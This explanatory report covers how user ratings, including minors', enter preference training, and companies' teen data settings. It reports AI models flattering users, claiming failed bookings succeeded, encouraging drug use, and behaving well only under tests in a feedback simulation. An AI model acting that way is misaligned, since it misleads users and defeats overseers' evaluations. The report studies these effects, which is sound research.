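# Should minors' conversations and ratings be used in the preference training of general AI models?

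## How chats and ratings are used to train a general model

Preference training makes a chat model more likely to give answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgments rates highly. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then show it questions with good answers so that it learns to reply. Preference training comes next and uses judgments that one answer is better than another. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its effect as largely a matter of style: tone, warmth, format and other qualities that are hard to write down as a rule. Much of the training in mathematics and code now relies on automatic checks of the result, but no such check exists for personal advice.

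Users of chat products supply some of the judgments used in preference training by rating answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some of the users who do this are minors, meaning anyone under 18. These products usually run on a general model, which serves users of all ages and for all purposes, so what the model learns from minors can also affect its answers to adults. A company therefore has to decide whether it may use minors' conversations in preference training, and whether minors' ratings should help determine what counts as a good answer. These questions are separate because a company can keep a conversation and discard its rating.

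Suppose a 15-year-old has quarrelled with a friend and asks a chatbot what to do. The app shows her two answers side by side. One says she was right and her friend owes her an apology. The other says her last message was harsh and suggests she admit it. She gives the flattering answer a thumbs-up.

### From the thumbs-up to a training label

When a user rates an answer, the company may keep the conversation as well as the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a three-year limit on keeping reviewed feedback. Feedback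 to Google includes up to the last 24 hours of a user's chats, even if the user has turned off the saving of their activity.

The next step is filtering. Companies do not publish their full training methods for their leading models, and OpenAI's fullest account dates from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) removed near-duplicate prompts, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personally identifiable information. Filters like these may catch a friend's surname, but they don't change whose preferences the ratings record. Screening the ratings themselves is harder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on the heart reactions that users left in the Meta AI chatbot. Users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one, so the team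 tried to screen out ratings that gave the wrong signal about safety. The gain was marginal, and they went on without major filtering.

Han and colleagues then labeled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Most of the zeros come from people who expressed no opinion. The team stored each answer with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, but they raised the share to 10% in their set of a million examples.

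### The reward model

People cannot grade every answer that a model writes during training. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps with 128 examples in each. So developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgments and hand out scores in the judges' place. For paired comparisons the usual basis is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

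Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a judge picks A. The reward model gives the answers the scores r(A) and r(B). The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A leads by one point, P is 73%, and if it leads by two, P is 88%.

The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert shows. Because a score has no meaning by itself, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy built from comparisons and warns against reading it as an absolute measure.

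The reward model learns to score answers from recorded choices. For each choice, the developers compute a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score for an answer, and adjust the model to reduce that loss. Suppose the girl chose the flattering answer, A, over the frank one, B, but the reward model at first scores B one point higher. It then gives her choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. The loss would fall to 0.69 if training made the scores equal, and to 0.31 if it put A one point ahead. The adjustment is strongest when a rating contradicts what the reward model already predicts.

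A single rating changes the reward model's scores very little. But it adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so many ratings that favor flattery will raise the scores of flattering answers even for people who never rated anything. The formula also has no term for who made the choice, so a 15-year-old's choice is treated the same as a 50-year-old's. Where the two groups disagree, the scores reflect a compromise that depends on how many comparisons each group supplied.

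### Training the chat model on the scores

In the second stage the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chat model towards higher scores. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the chat model writes to it, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. The chat model in training is π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answers that π tends to give have drifted from those of π₀. It is zero when the two behave identically. The number β sets the price of drifting.

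The penalty exists because the score is only a proxy. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *KTO* that without it, training a model to maximise reward can even make its output ungrammatical. Subtler failures appear first. For example, Han and colleagues' most heavily optimised model began saying goodbye for no reason, because users had often reacted to farewells with hearts.

The penalty slows every kind of change alike, though, and does not target flattery in particular. In the objective's known best solution, the odds of the model giving answer A instead of B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). For example, a model might at first give the flattering and the frank answer equally often, while the reward model scores the flattering one half a point higher, which corresponds to judges choosing it 62% of the time. The ideal trained model would then flatter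 62% of the time with β at 1 and 88% of the time with β at 0.25. A mild preference among the raters can thus become a strong tendency in the model. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect but don't predict its size.

Developers also usually combine ratings with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company weighs when choosing reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its written rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer. The company used thumbs data as an additional signal in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3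 for hearts. How much the girl's rating affects the model depends partly on weights like these, which users never see.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same Bradley–Terry formula to train the chat model directly on the pairs. A company may therefore have trained on user ratings even if it has no reward model built from them.

Companies can also use ratings to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their patterns of use. Han and colleagues compared the average score from their heart-predicting model with the hearts that ten successive versions of the chatbot received, and found a correlation of 0.95. They recommended using the score, alongside other checks, to decide whether to release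 new versions. So even if a company keeps minors' ratings out of training, those ratings can still influence which model everyone gets.

### Single thumbs and paired comparisons

The girl in the example saw two answers, so her thumb rating can be turned into a preference pair. Most thumb ratings apply to a single answer, so they don't provide the two answers that the Bradley–Terry model compares. Han and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary classifier to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart.

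Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the chat model on single labels, "desirable" or "undesirable", so a company can learn from its users without showing them two answers side by side. Their method, KTO, borrows from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky the idea that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss against a reference point. KTO compares each answer with a baseline that reflects the model's answers in general. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a later variant that takes its baseline from the average over good and bad examples in the current batch. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair in a preference dataset into one good and one bad example, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples.

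A single thumb is harder to interpret than a choice between two answers. When a user compares two answers, the person and the question stay the same and only the answer varies. A single thumb reflects the quality of the answer, but also the topic, the user's mood and how readily that user gives thumbs. At Meta, for example, hearts clustered in bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. If the girl had seen only the flattering answer, her thumb would show that she liked it, but not whether she would have liked the frank one more.

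### Five uses of one conversation

A company can use the quarrel conversation in at least five ways, and the girl's own judgment plays no part in several of them.

| Use | What training takes from the chat | Who decides what is good |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for others to label | Her question | An annotator or an AI grader |
| Example to imitate | Her question and a chosen answer | Whoever wrote or chose the answer |
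| Rated item | Question, answer and thumb | The girl |
| Source of implicit signals | Her later behaviour | The girl, as the company interprets her |
| Material for safety classifiers | Signs of danger or abuse | Safety staff and written policy |

Ouyang and colleagues relied on the first two. Their annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts, some from users and some written by the annotators. The second stage used another 31,000 user prompts without human labels. The chat model answered them and the reward model scored the answers. For imitation, the annotators wrote example answers themselves. Google's reviewers likewise suggest better responses to real chats. Lambert explains that developers usually exclude the user's words from the loss in this kind of training, so the model learns to produce the answer but not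 to reproduce the question. A company may also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to choose which answers the model imitates.

Implicit signals, meaning behaviour that a company treats as a judgment, are harder to keep out. Han and colleagues name continuing the chat, the mood of the next message and returning to the chatbot the following day. *DRIFT* (2025) searches a collection of real chats for signs of dissatisfaction. It finds 10,467 conversations with a dissatisfied user, but only 491 cases in which a revised answer then satisfied the user. In one method it tests, a model writes the preferred answer after seeing the user's complaint and the rejected answer without seeing it. Much behaviour is too ambiguous to treat as a judgment. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), in which a model scores users' reactions, classes silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort as unclear. If the girl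 rates nothing but comes back the next evening to talk about the friend again, one company may count her return as a success and another may ignore it. A rule that allows training on minors' chats but not on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would also need to cover implicit signals, or minors' preferences will still enter the training.

Safety classifiers are separate models that detect dangerous requests or answers. Google lists updating them among its uses of chats. Anthropic may train models for its Safeguards team on conversations flagged for safety review, and it lists this use separately from the user's choice to help improve Claude. The labels used to train these classifiers record whether something breaks a rule or signals a danger, not which answer someone prefers.

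### Who supplies the label

Paid annotators work from instructions, often after a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 of them, who agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. The team acknowledges that the result reflects the preferences of these annotators and of the researchers who instructed them, and that an annotator who reads only the prompt may misjudge what the user wanted. Han and colleagues argue for user ratings because of this gap between annotators and the people who use the product.

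An AI model can also compare answers in place of human raters, using written principles. In Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, a language model reads two answers and a principle, such as one about truthfulness, and picks the better answer. Lambert estimates that an AI judgment costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but low in bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. He finds that AI graders have not fully replaced people.

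An ordinary user knows what she meant by her question and rates the answers for free, but the 15-year-old is also involved in the quarrel she asked about. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the RLHF researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since this might encourage sycophancy. The concern applies to adults as much as to teenagers. An annotator instructed to penalise flattery would probably have chosen the frank answer, as would an AI grader given a principle about honesty. A company could therefore use the 15-year-old's question without her rating and have either of them judge the answers instead.

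## What training on users' ratings has done to models

Meta and OpenAI have both published accounts of training a general model on ordinary users' ratings. Meta ran a controlled experiment, and OpenAI explained what went wrong with the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. Both models pleased users in live tests, but both had become worse in ways the ratings did not capture.

### Meta's heart experiment

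Han and colleagues trained three versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight training gave to predicted hearts. They then randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot among the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each version.

They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the product. Among new users, a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up reactions was associated with 5% higher odds. People who already like a chatbot may react to it more and return more often, so the correlation does not prove that pleasing answers bring users back.

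| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Wrongful refusals | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 1% to about 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user can send many. The evidence for the larger gain is stronger, with an interval of roughly 19% to 37%.

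Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher, but percentages of a reward score mean little because the score has no fixed zero. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better sense of the size. Under it, the 0.25-point gap between the first and last rows corresponds to judges choosing the original model's answer about 56% of the time, and the 0.07-point gap at the lower weight corresponds to about 52%. The share of unsafe answers rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, although the weight on safety had not changed.

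Users probably noticed the change in tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The reward model behind this scored an answer with a heart above one without 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Training against it could therefore make the chat model more likeable without making it more accurate.

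The needless goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn.

The version with the lower weight showed no such obvious fault, and the researchers considered it a healthy balance. Yet both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model. In one example, where a user says the day is going badly, the original model's answer ends with a question about what is on the person's mind, while the answer that scored higher ends with reassurance and a list of resources. For the 15-year-old who has quarrelled with her friend, the most useful reply might be a question about what she wrote, which a model trained this way is less likely to ask.

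Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Han and colleagues report nothing about users' ages, so their paper cannot show how many of the hearts came from minors or whether minors' hearts affected the model differently from adults' hearts.

### Why refusals score badly

Meta's reward model gave some valid refusals low scores because users rarely reward them, and filtering the ratings barely helped. Han and colleagues do not explain why filtering did so little, but their labels suggest that it could not make up for the hearts users never gave to good refusals. A filter can only delete data, such as a heart on an unsafe answer or a refusal counted as a failure. The filtered data still contains many warm, compliant answers with hearts and hardly any refusals with them.

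*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two general problems with learning from users' reactions. A lack of reaction doesn't mean the user disliked the answer, and some kinds of answer draw more reactions than others, whatever their quality. Existing statistical corrections handle one problem or the other but fail when both occur together, as they do with refusals.

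Changing the labels may work better than deleting examples. *WildReward* (2026) builds a reward model from about 186,000 examples of how users responded in real conversations. Users often reacted badly when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request, so the researchers corrected those labels. They changed only a small number, but the reward model's results on the safety parts of standard benchmarks improved significantly. The comparison with deletion is indirect because the two teams used different data and tests. Relabeling also has a drawback in principle, because the company decides that its users' reactions to these refusals are wrong and replaces them with its own judgment.

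### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

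*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the ways the company normally shapes the model, so their use in training was not new. The April update combined an added reward based on these ratings with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

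Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores the flattering answer to the girl's question one point below the frank answer, and the thumbs reward scores it two points above. With weights of 0.9 on the main reward and 0.1 on the thumbs reward, the frank answer leads by 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, even though neither reward's scores have changed. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

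The company does not blame thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. It says memory can also make sycophancy worse in some cases, and later work supports this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a message designed to invite agreement. Agreement unwarranted by the facts rose in every model, by an average of seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models were not retrained, so a profile alone can produce the effect.

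*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the March version that OpenAI went back to after the update also had problems with sycophancy.

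#### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results instead, which it later called the wrong decision.

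Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found this version, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. HH had won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and management approved it.

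Under either explanation, the A/B test could not have revealed the fault, because a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Any company that trains on ratings needs another kind of evidence to judge whether the training went wrong.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to give hands-on testing more influence, let some users try new versions before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. HH did well on return visits, a longer-term measure than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings,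 and was still sycophantic.

### Whether people's preferences reward agreement

Evidence from public preference data is older than either case. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. A language model described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer was chosen. More truthful answers were also favored, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

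The same team tested the reward model used for Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower almost half the time. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

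Sharma and colleagues found mixed results when they measured how training affected sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback on arguments to what the user liked. It also became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But it repeated such mistakes less often when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers instead of training on its scores. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so they concluded that earlier training probably contributed too.

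Agreeing with a user is often right, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, therefore used a language model to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The model's judgments matched those of human judges on about 92% of test items. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who type their own prompts on a public website and choose between two models' answers. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries and was designed to capture differences in values.

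The overall preference for agreement was weak. In HH-RLHF the chosen answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. These figures are evidence against the claim that people always reward flattery.

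The results look less reassuring where users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. There the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and a slightly negative figure in Community Alignment. The girl's quarrel belongs in this category if she was in the wrong and says she was right. Arena voters are also the closest of the three groups to people rating answers in a chat app. The 23.4-point figure is rough, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 examples and this one may not have many more. In Chatbot Arena the preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points when more was at stake, while in HH-RLHF it fell.

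How a company asks for judgments may therefore matter as much as whom it asks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an Arena voter picks a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more carefully about values. They analysed the choices but did not train a model on them, so the gaps they found do not show how sycophantic a model trained on each dataset would become.

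### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the link between a biased reward and a sycophantic model. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the model's answers that agree with it before preference training. Under the standard objective, the ideal trained model changes that share by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

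Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. As before, r is the reward score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Agreement increases if m₁ is larger than m₀ and decreases if m₁ is smaller.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect of training depends heavily on how often the model agreed beforehand. Suppose every agreeing answer scores half a point above every correcting one, and β is 0.25. A model that agreed with the false belief 1% of the time would do so 7% of the time after training, and one that started at 10% would reach 45%. A model that reliably answers a question correctly has little agreement to amplify, but on a question such as who was right in a quarrel, its answers may be divided at the start.

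Averages of exponentials also weight extreme scores heavily. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is low, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many answers with ordinary scores. A reward model might therefore score corrections higher on average and still make a heavily trained chat model more likely to agree with users.

The same is true one step earlier, when raters compare the answers. Counting how often raters prefer flattery is not enough to predict what a model will learn from them, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends on the average log-odds, and log-odds grow without limit as a preference becomes nearly unanimous. Suppose raters make ten comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. In nine, 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 1% do. The agreeing answer wins nine of the ten comparisons, but the average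 log-odds of choosing it is slightly negative, so the reward model will score corrections higher.

To measure how often rewards are biased towards agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then had a chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates rose, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model better at correcting users on most questions but more likely to mislead them on a large minority, which an average over all questions would hide.

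Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that people with a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that share it, so sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as users do when they rate their own conversations. This is a more specific version of the open question that Lambert reports, and they did not test it. The large Chatbot Arena gap on invalid interpersonal claims fits the conjecture. The overall gaps fit it less well, since the gap was larger for HH-RLHF's paid crowdworkers than for Arena's voters, although those crowdworkers had to judge as if they were the user.

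#### Training on thumbs alone

Meta and OpenAI both balanced users' ratings with other rewards in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested training without that balance in a simulation. A small Llama model was trained on feedback from users simulated by other language models, using KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations modelled on therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear it. As a booking assistant, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because admitting the error brought poor ratings.

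In a further experiment, only some of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved normally with everyone else. It often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved its test scores more than its behaviour, and using AI judges to filter the training data sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

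These results show what a model can learn when it is rewarded based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and nothing counteracts that reward, but not how often this happens in a real product. The researchers wrote the simulated users to be exploitable and acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic.

### What companies do differently now

A second Meta team decided against training directly on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict thumbs, hearts, written feedback and whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, but found these predictions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. Users often gave no thumb to an early clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over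 questions. Users also tended to give thumbs at the end of a chat, among thanks and good wishes, which the paper links to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. Both patterns match the results of the heart experiment.

The team kept two of the predictions, for thumbs-up and for continuing the chat, and used them only as extra scores when ranking answers for the model to imitate. The main reward came from trained annotators. This work overlapped in time with the heart experiment, so it does not prove that Meta as a whole changed its approach.

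The goal was still engagement when annotators replaced users. The annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and the company judged each version of the model by how much people used it. The best versions raised the depth of engagement by up to 19.4%. The twelfth lowered it by 2.9%, even though a reward model trained on user conversations scored its answers above those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons. The team now treats a win rate above 65% in these comparisons as a warning that training has gone too far.

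In one of their smaller experiments, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The chat model's answers still went from an average of 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts. If a company discards minors' ratings but keeps their chats as prompts, the style of those chats may still influence the model.

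OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, introduces evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. These evaluations address the gap in testing that let the April update through. OpenAI still has a commercial incentive to make its models warm, however. The Decoder notes that the company brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities, also in October 2025.

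An AI model can judge the answers instead, but its instructions can contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. Those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. The team then trained a small Llama model twice for each value, once with rules that promoted the value and once with rules that promoted its opposite. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% after training on rules that promoted the values and 36.9% after training on rules that promoted their opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had no consistent effect. A company that replaces the girl's rating with an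 AI grader still has to check what the grader's rules reward.

### The missing comparison by age

All these findings concern users or raters in general. Neither Meta team reports users' ages, OpenAI has not said how many of the thumbs behind its April update came from minors, and the simulation had no human users. The findings therefore don't show whether teenagers' ratings pushed these models towards flattery more or less than adults' ratings did. Studies of adolescents offer indirect evidence on that point. A direct answer would require an experiment like Meta's, comparing two versions of a model that differ only in whether minors' ratings went into the reward. No company has published one.

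## Finding where minors' chats and ratings enter training

A company comparing models trained with and without minors' ratings would first have to find those ratings in its data, as would an auditor checking a promise to leave them out. For each service, they would need to know the minimum age, whether the company trains on chats by default, who can change that setting, and what happens when a user rates a response. The answers depend on the kind of account, so a 15-year-old can come under different rules in the same day.

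ChatGPT's training setting, labeled "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI may use a person's chats to improve its models. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* gives the general default. Its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* covers teenagers who have linked their account to a parent's, and its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* covers accounts that the company believes belong to someone under 18. The nearest equivalent in Google's Gemini is a setting called Keep Activity.

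ChatGPT's minimum age is 13, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* also requires a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Google lets children under 13 use Gemini if a parent turns on access, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

| User | Training default | Who can change it | A rating when training is off | Source for the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, adult | On | The user | OpenAI may use the whole conversation | OpenAI, 4 November 2026 |
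| ChatGPT, teenager linked to a parent | On | The parent only | No exemption stated | OpenAI, 30 November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, teenager not linked | No separate default stated | The teenager | No exemption stated | OpenAI, 28 November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, signed out | On, by implication | The user, in each browser | No separate rule stated | OpenAI, 4 November 2026 |
| Gemini, adult | Not stated | The user | Google may use up to 24 hours of chats | Google, 10 August 2026 |
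| Gemini, aged 13 to 17 | Not stated | No separate rule stated | No exemption stated | Google, 10 August 2026 |
| Gemini, under 13 | Keep Activity not available | Nobody | No exemption stated | Google, undated |
| Gemini, signed out | Google's general privacy policy applies | Not stated | Not stated | Google, 10 August 2026 |

The table gives both companies' rules on ratings as stated on their help pages in August 2026. If a company does not mention minors, that is not evidence that it exempts them or includes them.

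### Teenagers linked to a parent

A parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if both agree. The parent can manage several of the teenager's settings but cannot read the chats. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI listed the training setting as on by default for linked teenagers, who can see it but not change it. While the setting is on, OpenAI may let authorised staff and contractors read chats to improve its models and may send selected portions to outside firms for annotation.

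OpenAI has changed the default it lists for the training setting. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed it as off, but by 28 October OpenAI was listing it as on. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* also lists it as on and advises parents to turn it off. That guide is undated but came out after the August 2026 launch of a ChatGPT version for teenagers. When the controls first appeared, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) told parents that they could opt their teenagers out of training, which suggests that the setting was on by default. A screenshot in the announcement shows it on, but also shows image generation off, so it may depict an account that a parent had already adjusted.

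OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change in either direction. It may have turned the default off and later on again, or the August page may have been wrong. The difference matters to families who linked their accounts that summer, because a parent who read that training was off had no reason to check. An auditor can't settle this from help pages and would need OpenAI's record of each account's setting on each date.

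Linking accounts also changes who controls the training setting. A 15-year-old with her own account can turn training off herself, but once she accepts her mother's invitation to link, only her mother can. OpenAI does not say whether an earlier opt-out survives linking. If the defaults for linked accounts replace her settings, accepting the invitation would opt her back in. She can unlink at any time, though OpenAI then notifies her mother, and it does not say what happens to the training setting. It does say that unlinking lifts a parent's restriction on Health, a feature that can connect medical records.

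Turning training off mainly affects a teenager's future chats. OpenAI warns that some changes to parental controls apply only to new conversations, and its general opt-out promise is only to keep new conversations out of training. Because training is on by default, OpenAI may already have used what the teenager wrote before a parent turned it off.

The switch may not cover everything, either. Voice mode and the full working environments in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each have their own control for sharing data for training. OpenAI lists neither control among the settings that a parent manages. Parents can turn voice mode off, but that stops a teenager from using it rather than just keeping their data out of training.

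### Teenagers without a linked parent

Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra safeguards and study tools, if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if age prediction, based on account information and behaviour, suggests that they are under 18. No parent has to be involved. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes limits on sensitive content, break reminders and more controls for parents, but does not say whether training on teens' data is on or off by default. The help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, still did not say on 3 December.

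The training setting is probably on for these teenagers. OpenAI turns it on by default for personal accounts on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, with no stated exception for age, and ChatGPT for Teens is available on both free and paid personal plans. In its advice on age prediction, OpenAI also directs readers to the training setting if they want to control how it uses their data. It has just classed many of those readers as under 18, and they would not need the advice if the teen version already kept their chats out of training.

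OpenAI also compares its treatment of adults and teenagers side by side in *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which covers ads, health records, search and the video app Sora, but not training. This omission is weaker evidence than a statement would be, because OpenAI could be removing teenagers' chats later, when it assembles its training data. But if it were, it would have an obvious reason to tell parents.

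OpenAI shows no ads to teenagers on any plan, so it can treat accounts differently by age for commercial purposes. It could presumably use the same age category to keep teenagers' chats out of training. But the category is often an estimate based on signals such as the general topics of a user's chats and the times of day they use ChatGPT. Adults mistakenly moved into the teen version can correct this with a selfie or an identity document, but teenagers mistaken for adults have little reason to correct the error. A rule that relied on the category would therefore fail to exclude those teenagers' chats.

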